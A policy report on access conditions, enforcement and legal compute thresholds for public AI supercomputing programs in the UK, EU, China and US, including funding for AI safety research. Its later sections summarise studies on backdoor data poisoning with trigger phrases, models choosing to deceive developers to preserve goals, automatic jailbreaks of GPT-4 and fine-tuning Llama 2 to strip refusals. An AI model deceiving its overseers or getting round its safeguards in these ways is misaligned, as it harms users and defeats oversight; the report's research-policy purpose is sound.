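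If the state requires every developer of a public chatbot to register it, the voucher's registration condition adds no new duty. But if a city refuses to pay until it sees proof of registration, the city becomes a second enforcer of the national rule. A startup that had hoped to launch first and register later would then lose up to half the value of its computing. Davies and Vipra don't say whether cities require this proof or what a developer has to submit, so it is unclear whether registration involves a safety test.

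A city that hands out compute vouchers can't easily check how startups use them. It can ask the cloud company for an invoice showing how many hours a startup bought, but it usually can't see the jobs the startup ran. India's subsidy for private computing has the same weakness, although India forbids recipients to resell the compute, and an auditor could look for resale in the accounts.

### Who checks what

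The table lists the main conditions each program has published. It includes ACCESS, which gives US researchers time on computers at many sites. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) is a useful comparison because it shares enforcement among several people and organisations.

| Program | Condition | Stage | Who checks | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK research route | Explain ethical issues and how the team will manage them | Application | Other applicants | Lower chance of an award |
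| UK research route | Stay within the approved project, obey AI law, share results, avoid commercial use | During use | University of Bristol, with UKRI | Suspension, halted jobs, loss of access |
| UK startup route | Pass due diligence and obey the law | Before and after the award | Sovereign AI | Not specified |
| EU AI Factories | Acknowledge the machine, help publicise results, submit a report | Mostly after use | EuroHPC JU | Not specified in the general commitments |
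| EU gigafactories (planned) | Get approval for sensitive foreign access; report yearly on use of EU time | During operation | Public governance body and Governing Board | Refusal of approval; others depend on the hosting agreement |
| Chinese city vouchers | Meet local requirements; register language models | Varies | Varies by province and city | Not specified |
| US ACCESS | Do open research, stay within the approved project, meet research security rules | During use, with yearly renewal of consent | Project leader, ACCESS and the sites that own the machines | Suspension or loss of access |

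None of these conditions explicitly requires a test for dangerous abilities, although China's registration could involve one. The conditions with the clearest sanctions mostly concern security, identity and staying within the approved project, which are also the easiest to check. An operator can tell whether someone has shared a password much more easily than whether a team has tested a model well.

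The pattern fits what Davies and Vipra heard in interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts and in two roundtables. In most of the places they studied, officials were exploring conditions on access, most commonly requirements to publish openly and use particular licences. Davies and Vipra also list "development practices and safety requirements" among common conditions, but give no example of a program that cut someone off for failing to meet one. Their evidence is what people told them about programs in 2024 and early 2025. The current terms at Bristol and ACCESS still emphasize open research.

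Programs probably require publication partly because public compute grew out of academic supercomputing, where researchers already want to publish. The rule adds little work for them, gives taxpayers a visible result, and is easy to enforce because anyone can search for the paper. A safety testing rule would require work that researchers don't already want to do, give taxpayers less to see, and be harder to enforce.

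Davies and Vipra found that few programs asked for equity or a share of profits, which they attributed to the programs' focus on basic research. The UK's right of first refusal suggests that this changes when a government gives compute to companies with products to sell. Safety conditions could also become more common then, because companies are more likely than most academic groups to release a model to the public. So far, at least on the UK route, the government has moved faster to secure a return on its compute than to set safety conditions.

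Davies and Vipra's third recommendation is that governments explore conditions on access more fully. A program might require users to publish findings and share trained models while still allowing commercial use later. The safety testing they suggest relies on help from regulators and standards bodies. That help matters because staff at a university computing centre know how to keep 5,000 chips running but may know very little about biological weapons. Davies and Vipra also point out that research funders, universities and regulators hold many of the relevant powers, so an operator might need several other organisations to agree before it could require testing.

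### What an operator can see

*AIRRPORT* (Alam, 2026) describes the online system through which people apply for and manage time on the UK's AI Research Resource. The process consists of application, assessment, award, access and accounting. Before anyone logs in, applicants supply information for compliance checks, the body running the call reviews it, and the organisation that controls the capacity must approve compliance. The computing centre then applies its own access controls and keeps logs, and the owner of the capacity can order an audit at any time. Between its launch in July 2025 and February 2026, the system handled about 900 projects and 2,000 users.

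Programs police identity more closely than their other conditions. Under the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy*, each person gets a separate user ID for every project and logs in through an approved institution, such as their university. The centre may also require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. ACCESS makes each project's leader responsible for vetting everyone who joins, removing people who leave, and making sure that no member is subject to a research security ban. An operator can therefore trace a job to a named person, which a company selling cloud computing to an anonymous reseller may be unable to do.

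Once a job starts, the software that allocates the chips typically records who ran it, under which project, on how many chips, and when it started and finished. Suppose a team runs one job on 512 chips for 20 days. The operator can see that the job used about 246,000 GPU hours, and can multiply those hours by the chips' top speed to calculate the most arithmetic the job could have done. It can also reasonably guess that the team was training a fairly large model, because few other tasks keep hundreds of chips busy together for weeks. If the approved project was a small program for sorting medical images, someone should ask why the job was so large.

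The same record doesn't show whether the team trained the model on novels or virus genomes, whether they removed dangerous material from the training data, or whether the finished model refuses harmful requests.

Small jobs are even harder to interpret. To test a model, a team runs it on a list of questions, which might occupy eight chips for an afternoon. Using the model to summarise scientific papers could produce an identical record. A team can also retrain someone else's open-weight model to remove its safeguards, using a tiny fraction of the compute that the original training took. An operator looking for huge jobs would miss this.

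Data transfers can also suggest that a team has taken its model off the machine. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at the usual two bytes per parameter, fills about 140 gigabytes. If a team copies out a file of that size soon after a long training job, the file is probably the model, although a dataset can be just as large. The operator cannot see what the team does with the model after that.

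An operator that wants to know more has to look at the code, the data or the model. Bristol's contract requires users to supply information about their software, data and results when the university reasonably asks for it to check that they are keeping to the terms. No term currently requires a safety test, so the university would struggle to justify asking for the results of one. Adding a testing condition would also give Bristol the right to demand evidence that users had met it.

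The operator of a public machine, unlike a voucher office, could also have the finished model tested, because the model is on the operator's own storage when training ends. With the team's permission, the operator could run a standard test itself, or ask the AI Security Institute to do so, before the team copied the model elsewhere. This would prevent a team from passing off a careless test as a careful one. The computing would cost little. The operator would mainly need people who could interpret the results, and developers would need to trust it with their most valuable asset.

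Bristol is already building something similar for sensitive data. Alam describes an extended process where the organisation responsible for a dataset has to approve its use and then carries out periodic reviews. A safety body could take the same role for a project that might produce a dangerous model. Alam lists these data checks as still in progress, so it isn't yet known how much they slow projects down. Speed is one of the system's main aims, and users are supposed to get from an idea to a running project in days to weeks.

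### From a first breach to a closed account

Bristol's policy bans a long list of uses, including personal storage, spam, copyright infringement and attempts to identify people from anonymised data. Users may not mine cryptocurrency except for approved research. The policy also bans any use that falls outside the scope of the approved project or brings the university into disrepute. Nothing on the list deals with a model's dangerous abilities, but a project that trained a model with such abilities without saying so could breach the rule about scope.

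One of the bans includes an exception that is a promising precedent for safety research. Researchers who need to handle extremist material for legitimate work must first get written permission from a research ethics committee. The university's information security staff and the director of the computing centre should then be notified of the approval. Some safety research involves making a model behave dangerously in order to study it. A similar permission rule would let this research continue under supervision, whereas a flat ban would stop it along with the misuse.

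The computing centre deals with minor breaches of the rules itself, and may inform the project leader and the agency that awarded the computing time. Serious or repeated breaches go to disciplinary procedures. Users should then expect to lose access while the centre investigates, and may lose it permanently. The university can also stop a running program immediately if it needs to protect the machine, other users or its own legitimate interests.

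Suspension during an investigation is a strong threat because it begins before anyone has proved anything. A startup three weeks from a product launch could lose more from the delay than from the missing GPU hours. The delay adds to the penalty for being caught, but it also means that a false accusation can do real damage. Operators may hesitate to suspend access over something as debatable as the quality of a safety test.

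Users can also be liable under the contract after their award ends. Bristol can take legal action if a user's breach causes it loss, including damage to its reputation, and users must cover certain claims that outsiders bring against the university. But these clauses protect the university, so it could recover little if a model harmed people without leading to a claim against Bristol or damaging its reputation.

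ACCESS lets more parties suspend a user. The organisation that granted access, the project leader and the site that owns the machine can each do so. A project leader who is worried about a student's risky experiment can therefore stop it without convincing a committee. Project leaders know best what their teams are doing, but they also have the most to gain from finishing the work, so they are better at catching a colleague's carelessness than at policing their own conduct.

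Neither Bristol's policy nor ACCESS's gives figures for suspensions, so it is unclear how often operators use these powers. A record of anonymized cases would help, because developers judge a threat partly by whether anyone has carried it out.

### Do conditions drive useful research away?

Davies and Vipra caution in their own proposal that overly restrictive requirements could deter valuable research and innovation. Applicants with the least time and money are the most likely to give up. A large company has lawyers who can read a 20-page condition, while a doctoral student with an idea about crop disease may not apply. Most research projects on public machines carry little risk of catastrophic misuse, so imposing a heavy condition on all of them would waste a lot of effort to catch the few risky ones.

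Vague conditions may deter applicants as much as demanding ones do. An applicant can plan for a test that takes three days, but a requirement to be "trustworthy and ethical" is harder to plan for because the applicant can't tell in advance whether the project will pass.

The objection is weaker against small, precise conditions, because public programs already ask applicants for a fair amount of work. On the UK research route, an applicant reviewing five rival proposals at two hours each would spend ten hours on them. A short safety statement would take less time, and many teams could write only "this project does not train or alter a general-purpose or biological model".

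Programs can require more safety work for larger awards. One simple rule would cap the expected cost of that work at 5% of the award's market value. At the rental price of $2.74 per GPU hour, the cap for a team with 50,000 hours would be about $6,900, enough for some standard tests and a few days of someone's time. It would be about $137,000 for a startup with 1 million hours and about $192,000 for a project with the maximum research award of 1.4 million hours. Neither amount would cover the $700,000 of safety work and delay in the earlier startup example, but either could pay for serious testing. The 5% figure is only an illustration, and a funder could raise it for the riskiest work.

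Funders already vary other terms by the size of the project or organisation and the type of research. EuroHPC JU puts its largest industrial projects through evaluation rounds that its smallest ones skip. On UKRI's earlier route, free compute could cover up to 70% of an industrial research project's cost for small organisations and 50% for large ones. For experimental development, which is closer to a finished product, the limits were 45% and 25%. A safety condition could vary in the same way, with lighter duties for a small laboratory doing basic research and heavier ones for a large company preparing a release.

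Scaling tests by award size gives applicants an incentive to split projects up. UKRI lets an organisation submit any number of applications, although each person can lead only one. A company that wanted to avoid the heavier tests could ask four employees to apply for 250,000 GPU hours each. To prevent this, a funder would have to check for related awards and add them up, which the UK's single application system should make fairly easy.

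Size is also a poor guide to danger, as small biology models show. A funder could therefore ask every applicant whether the project will train or alter a model on data about pathogens, build agents that can break into computer systems, or release the model's weights. Answering yes to any of these would trigger a closer review whatever the size of the award, while other applicants would have almost no extra work. Some applicants would be tempted to answer no falsely, but if the questions formed part of due diligence, Bristol's existing warranty would make a false answer a breach of contract, even if the project had used only a few hundred GPU hours.

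## What public machines can train and which safety laws apply

Laws aimed at the most dangerous AI models mostly apply based on the total FLOP used to train a model. Public programs allocate GPU hours, so working out which laws an award could trigger requires converting those hours to FLOP.

### From GPU hours to FLOP

FLOP = GPU hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

The 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Peak operations per second is the chip's top speed, and utilisation is the share of that speed a training run achieves. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its Llama 3 models, so 40% is a reasonable assumption here.

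According to UKRI, Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips are Nvidia GH200s, which combine a GPU with an ordinary processor. Each can do about 10¹⁵ (a million billion) operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Nagar and Eaves estimate that the US pilot has 3.77 exaFLOPS of computing power, equivalent to about 5,000 Nvidia H100s, or 0.75 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip. The H100 and GH200 use the same generation of GPU, so this rough check suggests that 10¹⁵ is about right, perhaps slightly high.

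On these assumptions one GPU hour yields 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

| Allocation on Isambard-AI | GPU hours | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10²⁵ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest award in the research call | 50,000 | 7.2 × 10²² | 0.7% |
| Largest startup award | 1 million | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 14% |
| Largest award in the research call | 1.4 million | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 20% |
| Entire research call | 8 million | 1.15 × 10²⁵ | 115% |
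| Whole machine for 90 days | 11.8 million | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 169% |

The last column uses 10²⁵ FLOP because that is the lowest of the main legal thresholds for extra safety duties. The largest research award provides a fifth of that, which is still enough to train GPT-3 about six times. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, the word or piece of a word that a language model reads. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

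The result doesn't depend much on the assumptions. For a single research award to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, each chip would have to do about 2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. That is five times the assumed rate and roughly the chip's theoretical maximum in faster 8-bit arithmetic, with no time lost.

If the government gave one team all of Isambard-AI, the team would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 53 days and reach 10²⁶ in about 17 months.

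### Three legal thresholds

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", though its developer can argue otherwise. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025), a developer of such a model who follows the EU's voluntary code must write a safety framework, test the model for dangerous abilities, decide whether the risks are acceptable before release, and send regulators a report. The developer must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, unless a similarly safe model is already available. Developers who don't follow the code must comply with the Act in other ways. On the timetable published in 2025, the European Commission could start enforcing these rules in August 2026.

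California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Frontier developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part in them. Frontier developers with less revenue publish a shorter report without a risk assessment, but must still report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

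South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its implementing decree also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, together with further tests of how advanced and risky the system is. The developer of a system that meets these criteria must assess and reduce its risks throughout its life.

None of the bills from California's 2026 legislative session among the key takeaways in WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) changes the state's 10²⁶ threshold. Two of the bills it highlights, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up a system for auditing AI. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists which companies the rules should cover among the choices California still faces. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so those choices may matter elsewhere.

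No single UK award comes near the Californian or Korean threshold, and none reaches the European one. A program that wants a team to test its model for dangerous abilities before release will normally have to require this itself.

The Commission can still apply the EU's heavier duties to a model below 10²⁵ FLOP by designating it a systemic risk, if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be comparable to those of models above that threshold. This could apply to an unusually capable model trained on a public machine, but only after someone noticed it.

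### What the EU exempts

The AI Act has lighter duties for ordinary general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest 10²³ FLOP of training compute as a rough sign that a model that generates language or images is general-purpose. The smallest UK award is just under that figure, and the largest is twenty times that figure. So a team that used a large award to train a chatbot and offered it in the EU might have to meet these duties, but would not have to test it for dangerous abilities.

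Two exemptions narrow the Act's reach further. One covers models that someone develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. A university group that trains a model to study how language models learn, and never offers it to anyone else, has no duties under the Act. The exemption becomes hard to claim once the group posts the model for companies to build into products, because research is then no longer its sole purpose.

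The other exemption is for free and open-source models, whose developers don't have to prepare the documentation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, they lose this exemption if the model poses systemic risk. Research programs often require users to share their results, so many models trained on public machines will qualify for one exemption or the other.

Both exemptions are reasonable ways to protect open science. Together with the 10²⁵ threshold, they also leave the typical user of public compute with almost no safety duties under the AI Act for the model it trains.

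### Adding awards together

A developer could pass 10²⁵ FLOP by combining several research awards, but this is too unlikely to worry about. Five of the largest awards would supply just over that amount, and the eligibility rules let one organisation apply for all five. However, they would take 7 million of the 8 million GPU hours in the call, and UKRI divides the hours among separate pools of reviewers. The organisation would also need five project leaders to win at once in a competition that is partly a lottery.

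A startup could more easily mix public and private compute, for example by doing a fifth of its training at Bristol and renting chips for the rest. The EU threshold applies to all the compute used to train a model, whoever owns the chips, so the startup would have to notify the Commission when its total passed the threshold. Bristol's operators would only see the fifth done there. A public compute program could require applicants to declare the total compute they plan to use on a model, including compute from elsewhere.

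### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, weakens the argument from size much more. Suppose a team fine-tunes an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens of specialist text. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, this takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 290 GPU hours. The smallest UK award provides about 170 times that much. The team gets nearly all the abilities that the original developer paid for, plus whatever the new data added, but possibly without the original safeguards.

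Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a team that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a third is 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the entire UK research call provides. Even for a model at the 10²⁵ threshold, a third is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the largest award. A UK team could therefore modify a model that regulators consider a systemic risk without taking on the systemic-risk duties.

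SB 53 has a similar result for a different reason. Its compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good outputs. A fine-tuned version of a frontier model might therefore also count as a frontier model. But the California Legislature defined a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold when training the model. On a plain reading, a team that uses 290 GPU hours to fine-tune someone else's model isn't a frontier developer, and the duties stay with the original developer, which may know nothing about the new version.

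Drafting the rules this way makes some sense, because thousands of people fine-tune models for harmless purposes and making each of them write a catastrophic risk framework would be absurd. A public program is in a better position than a legislature because it has only a few hundred projects and an application form for each. It can ask which model a team plans to start from and whether the team will remove safeguards.

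### Ability without a large training run

Developers can also make a model more capable after training. Nagar and Eaves point to OpenAI's o-series models, which solve harder problems when they use more compute to work out an answer. Neither the calculation above nor SB 53's definition includes this compute. Without training anything, a team could use its whole award to run a strong open-weight model for longer on each problem, or to link copies of it into a group of agents.

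Specialised models fall outside these laws for another reason. SB 53 applies only to foundation models, which it defines as models trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model trained only on virus genomes to predict the effects of mutations would probably fail all three tests, and so be outside the law whether it was trained with 10²² or 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU's systemic-risk rules are also limited to general-purpose models. For a program whose priority areas include engineering biology, this may be the most important gap, and lowering the compute thresholds would not close it.

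Better training methods also weaken any fixed compute threshold. If researchers halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, in three years the largest UK award could train a model as capable as one that takes 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. That amount is above the EU threshold, but the new model would use far less compute than the threshold.

California's legislators included a finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary. For now, they aimed to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". That approach is defensible if new dangers appear first in the largest models, because regulators then get some warning before smaller developers catch up. It is less reassuring when a small team can download a recent large model and build on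 it.

### Public and private scale

In August 2025, Nagar and Eaves estimated the US pilot's compute at about 5,000 H100s, which they considered too little for the whole country's research community. A team using all of it to train a single model would have needed about 77 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than two years to reach 10²⁶.

At around the same time, xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, then one of the largest in the world, held roughly 200,000 Nvidia chips. Assuming a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and 40% utilisation, it could have performed 10²⁵ FLOP in about a day and a half and 10²⁶ in about two weeks.

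The gap is larger now. The nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 would have paid for about 3.6 billion H100 hours at $2.74 each, over 400 times the UK's entire research call. This is a rough comparison, because not all of that money went on training and a company of that size pays different prices, but it is hard to think of a correction that would make the two amounts comparable.

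This is why the safety laws rarely apply to models trained through public compute programs. A company that can afford 10²⁶ FLOP doesn't need a public machine, and a university group that does need one is unlikely to get anywhere near that much compute. California put safety rules and a public compute program into the same law.

### CalCompute

SB 53 contains both rules for frontier developers and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The plan had already appeared in a stricter bill, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The April 2024 draft of that bill made research into deploying large AI models safely and securely CalCompute's main focus. Before passing the bill, legislators broadened the aim to AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable," which made safety one of four qualities instead of the main purpose. Governor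 Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but SB 53 kept the broader wording. It sets two specific goals for the cluster, which are research that benefits the public and wider access to compute.

SB 53 provides for a consortium to design the CalCompute cluster, but not for building it. The consortium is to have 14 unpaid members, drawn from universities, labour organisations, public interest groups and technical experts. It must report by 1 January 2027 on costs, possible funding and governance. CalCompute must include a "fully owned and hosted" cloud platform, and the consortium must try to place CalCompute within the University of California.

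The report must also recommend "parameters for use", including how to decide which users and projects get support. These parameters could include access conditions. The law has no safety requirement for CalCompute's users, and its duties for frontier developers wouldn't apply to most of them. Whether a biology startup using the cluster had to test its model would therefore depend on what the consortium recommended and the state adopted.

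A clause at the end of the California Legislature's CalCompute section says that none of this takes effect until the state provides money, which it hasn't done so far. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reports that CalCompute dropped out of the state budget during a review in May 2026. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *General Fund Discretionary Spending in the 2026‑27 Spending Plan* (2026) has no line for it either. The $5.3 million in the plan for stadium lighting at UC Berkeley would have bought about 1.9 million GPU hours at $2.74 an hour.

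An independent group that had been working with the state's Government Operations Agency then formed its own consortium, with the agency's approval. It includes researchers from seven California universities. By December 2026 the group was mapping the state's existing computing resources and expected to publish its report by 1 January. This work is useful, but the members are volunteers, whereas the agency and legislative leaders would appoint the members of the body SB 53 describes. The Legislature will have the group's report, but the state will still not have a computing cluster.

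The group's director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that safety oversight was "a very important aspect" of the project but a small one compared with giving communities some control over AI. The Government Operations Agency has put more emphasis on safety. In a report published on 16 November, it proposed CalCompute as a publicly owned resource on which independent researchers could test advanced AI systems and evaluate safety measures. This is close to the purpose in the April 2024 draft.

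The agency would pay for it with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organisations, the auditors that SB 813 provides for. If developers spent $100 million a year on verification, a 5% surcharge would raise $5 million. That would rent about 1.8 million GPU hours, enough to keep about 200 chips running all year. This is too little to train a frontier model but enough to run many standard tests. However, the income would depend on how much verification developers buy. If verification is voluntary, developers can avoid the surcharge by skipping it, and CalCompute would have the least money in the years when developers did the least checking.

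Mandatory testing would solve that problem. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release about the same report, proposes independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, with baseline standards for "all AI companies". The Legislature has yet to act on these recommendations. If it passed a law covering all AI companies, a startup using a public machine could be required to have its model tested, however few GPU hours it had used. University laboratories, the largest group of public compute users, might still be exempt because they aren't companies.

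## Compute and model access reserved for safety research

A program can also support safety research directly by reserving free time on a public machine for safety researchers. The machine's other users take on no new duties, and the program needs neither a law nor a test that developers might fake. However, it must have a way to tell safety research from other work.

Reserving compute still makes other users wait longer. The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* reports that every call for time on the machine has drawn more demand than it could meet, so other teams would have used any hours that were reserved. If a funder reserved 5% of Isambard-AI, that would be about 2.4 million GPU hours a year, worth $6.5 million at the H100 rental price of $2.74 an hour. Those hours would cover 47 of the smallest awards in UKRI's research call.

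A fixed share also wastes computing hours whenever safety researchers have nothing ready to run. Priority access avoids this waste by letting a safety body jump the queue when it needs to, but other users can't predict how much time they will lose.

### The AI Security Institute's place in the queue

The UK gives its AI Security Institute (AISI) priority access to computing. AISI, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced AI models and studies how to make them safer. AISI's *About* page values this computing at over £1.5 billion. The figure covers the AI Research Resource and the UK's program for exascale supercomputers, which can do at least a billion billion operations per second. AISI's own funding is £66 million a year.

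The £1.5 billion is the value of machines that AISI shares with other users, so it is a poor guide to how much computing the institute gets. AISI gives no figure for the hours it has used, though the number could matter a lot to other users. On Isambard-AI alone, the difference between AISI using 1% and 20% of a year's GPU hours is about 9 million hours, more than UKRI's entire research call. A published yearly total would let outsiders judge how much computing time the arrangement takes from other users.

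### Three studies and what they needed

More is known about how safety researchers used the machine. The University of Bristol's account of the machine's first year describes two AISI projects, and AISI also gave an outside group access for another study.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, examines data poisoning. In this attack, someone plants documents in a model's training data so that the model misbehaves when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce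 gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were too few. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

A study like this uses a lot of compute because it repeats the same training run with small changes. Training the 72 models would take about 175,000 GPU hours on chips like Isambard-AI's, assuming six operations per parameter per token. The whole of Isambard-AI could train them in 32 hours.

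The other project concerned alignment, which means making an AI system reliably act as people intend. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the stories and articles about AI in a model's training data affect how the model behaves. Three of the six authors came from Geodesic Research, a nonprofit, and one worked at AISI. The team trained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, varying only the text about AI. They then gave each version thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its own goals.

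Adding invented documents about AI systems behaving well, about 1% of the training data, cut how often a model chose the misaligned action from 45% to 9% on questions that matched the documents' topics. Documents about AI systems behaving badly raised it to 51%. The gap remained after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained without the invented documents still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the version trained with good examples. These results come from small models answering two-choice questions, so they are better evidence of a model's tendencies than of what a powerful model would do in a real job.

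Each full training run took about 20,000 H100 hours. The largest award on the AI Research Resource's entry-level route is half that, at 10,000 GPU hours, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*. A safety group limited to that route couldn't have finished training one of these models.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) addresses training data that teaches a model useful skills and bad habits at the same time. The outside group behind the study came largely from Geodesic Research, and the paper's acknowledgements credit AISI's grant of time on Isambard-AI with making the work possible. The group invented a new token to mark a "quarantine" and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave only inside it. They then trained the model to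 give dangerous advice inside the quarantine, removed the token and tested how the model behaved.

A model trained on documents about several kinds of unsafe behaviour gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same instructions but had never learned what the token meant. However, a simpler existing method, which instructs the model to give dangerous advice during the harmful training and then drops that instruction, reduced risky advice further. The new method also did not work reliably on a smaller and a larger model from the same family. This result is useful to other researchers, but a company with a product to sell would have had less reason to use compute on it and publish it.

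### Grants with cloud credits

Researchers need salaries as well as compute. AISI's Alignment Project provides money, compute and advice, funded by a coalition of governments, charities and companies, including the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS). OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total.

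The first round opened in July 2025. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one application in thirteen. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. Recipients included economists and physicists as well as AI researchers.

AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* required applicants to meet five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and a team able to deliver. An AISI researcher helped each shortlisted team improve its proposal, and a separate panel then judged it. The project pays its grants monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its milestones, so it can withhold money throughout the grant, unlike a program that hands over its GPU hours at the start. Payment in arrears is harder on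 small nonprofits, which have to cover a month's salaries before the money arrives.

Private companies supply part of the compute. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation in the coalition, put AWS's contribution at up to £5 million in cloud credits. At $1.30 to the pound and the $2.74 rental price, that would buy about 2.4 million H100 hours, or an average of 40,000 for each project, enough for about two training runs of the size Tice and colleagues used. AWS's prices may be higher, in which case the credits would buy less.

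Relying on companies gives researchers more compute than the government alone was offering them, and sometimes access to models they couldn't otherwise study. It also makes them less independent. Under the guidance, each funder may score applications by its own criteria, so a company could favour topics that suit it. There is no sign that any has done so, but an outsider can't easily check. O'Brien and colleagues had credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for their models, and one team member worked at OpenAI. Neither fact makes the results wrong, and the team reported plainly that a simpler method beat its own. Still, a researcher planning to publish something embarrassing about a company's main product might prefer a public machine.

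The project has also proved less permanent than its funders suggested. In February 2026, the government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. By August, AISI had closed applications and said on its *The Alignment Project* website that a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. AISI had told more than 700 unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for future rounds, but they now have no round to enter. Safety research needs people who will spend years on a problem, and an economist who has just started working on alignment may return to other topics if the funding looks like a one-off.

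### A cluster that does only safety research

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, reserves an entire computing cluster for research on the safety of machine learning, which none of the public programs described so far does. The cluster has 256 Nvidia A100 chips and is free for this research, and a dedicated team helps people use it.

Researchers on this cluster don't compete with fusion projects for computing time. But the cluster is small, and its A100 chips are roughly a third as fast as the newer H100s, so one of Tice and colleagues' training runs would occupy all of it for about ten days. By September 2025, CAIS was accepting new outside users only if they already had a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences. This saves CAIS from having to choose among applicants, but it excludes good researchers whom Schmidt Sciences has turned down.

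The cluster has supported work that companies might not have paid for. One team found an automatic way to get around the safeguards on GPT-4 and other models. Another spent a few hundred dollars retraining Meta's Llama 2 until it refused fewer than 1% of harmful requests. A third built a lie detector that works by asking a model unrelated questions after a suspected lie.

CAIS also lists a project on detecting Android malware and one showing that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer that "B is A". Both are worthwhile, but neither is obviously aimed at preventing an AI system from causing serious harm. Even an organisation devoted to safety defines safety research loosely, and a public funder under pressure to show a large safety program could define it more loosely.

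### Access to models that already exist

Training a new model is an expensive way to study one that a company has already built. While the US was planning its National AI Research Resource, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* that the resource should also give academics structured access to finished models. They expected the most capable models to become available mainly through APIs (application programming interfaces), which let researchers send requests to a model running on someone else's machine.

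Much of their argument rests on cost. They estimated that the computing for a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 cost about $24, and certainly less than $100, while Google's PaLM cost between $9 million and $17 million to train. For about $9.5 million, the cost of training one large model of that period, a government could give each of roughly 19,000 American doctoral students in AI $500 for computing, five times the upper estimate for the bias study. Testing has become more expensive since then, particularly for agents that work for hours on one task, but it still costs far less than training a leading model.

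Under their proposal, the national resource would run a platform that connected researchers to models on its own machines and on companies' machines. Researchers could spend their public compute budget on either. Most models would be easy to use, but researchers would have to apply separately for those that could do the most harm, and the platform would monitor for suspicious requests. Heim and Anderljung (2022) formally put the idea to the government task force designing the resource in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, adding that larger awards of compute should face stricter review.

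The platform would also help academics share their own models. A Bristol team whose model was too dangerous to publish could let other scientists use it on the platform without giving everyone a copy.

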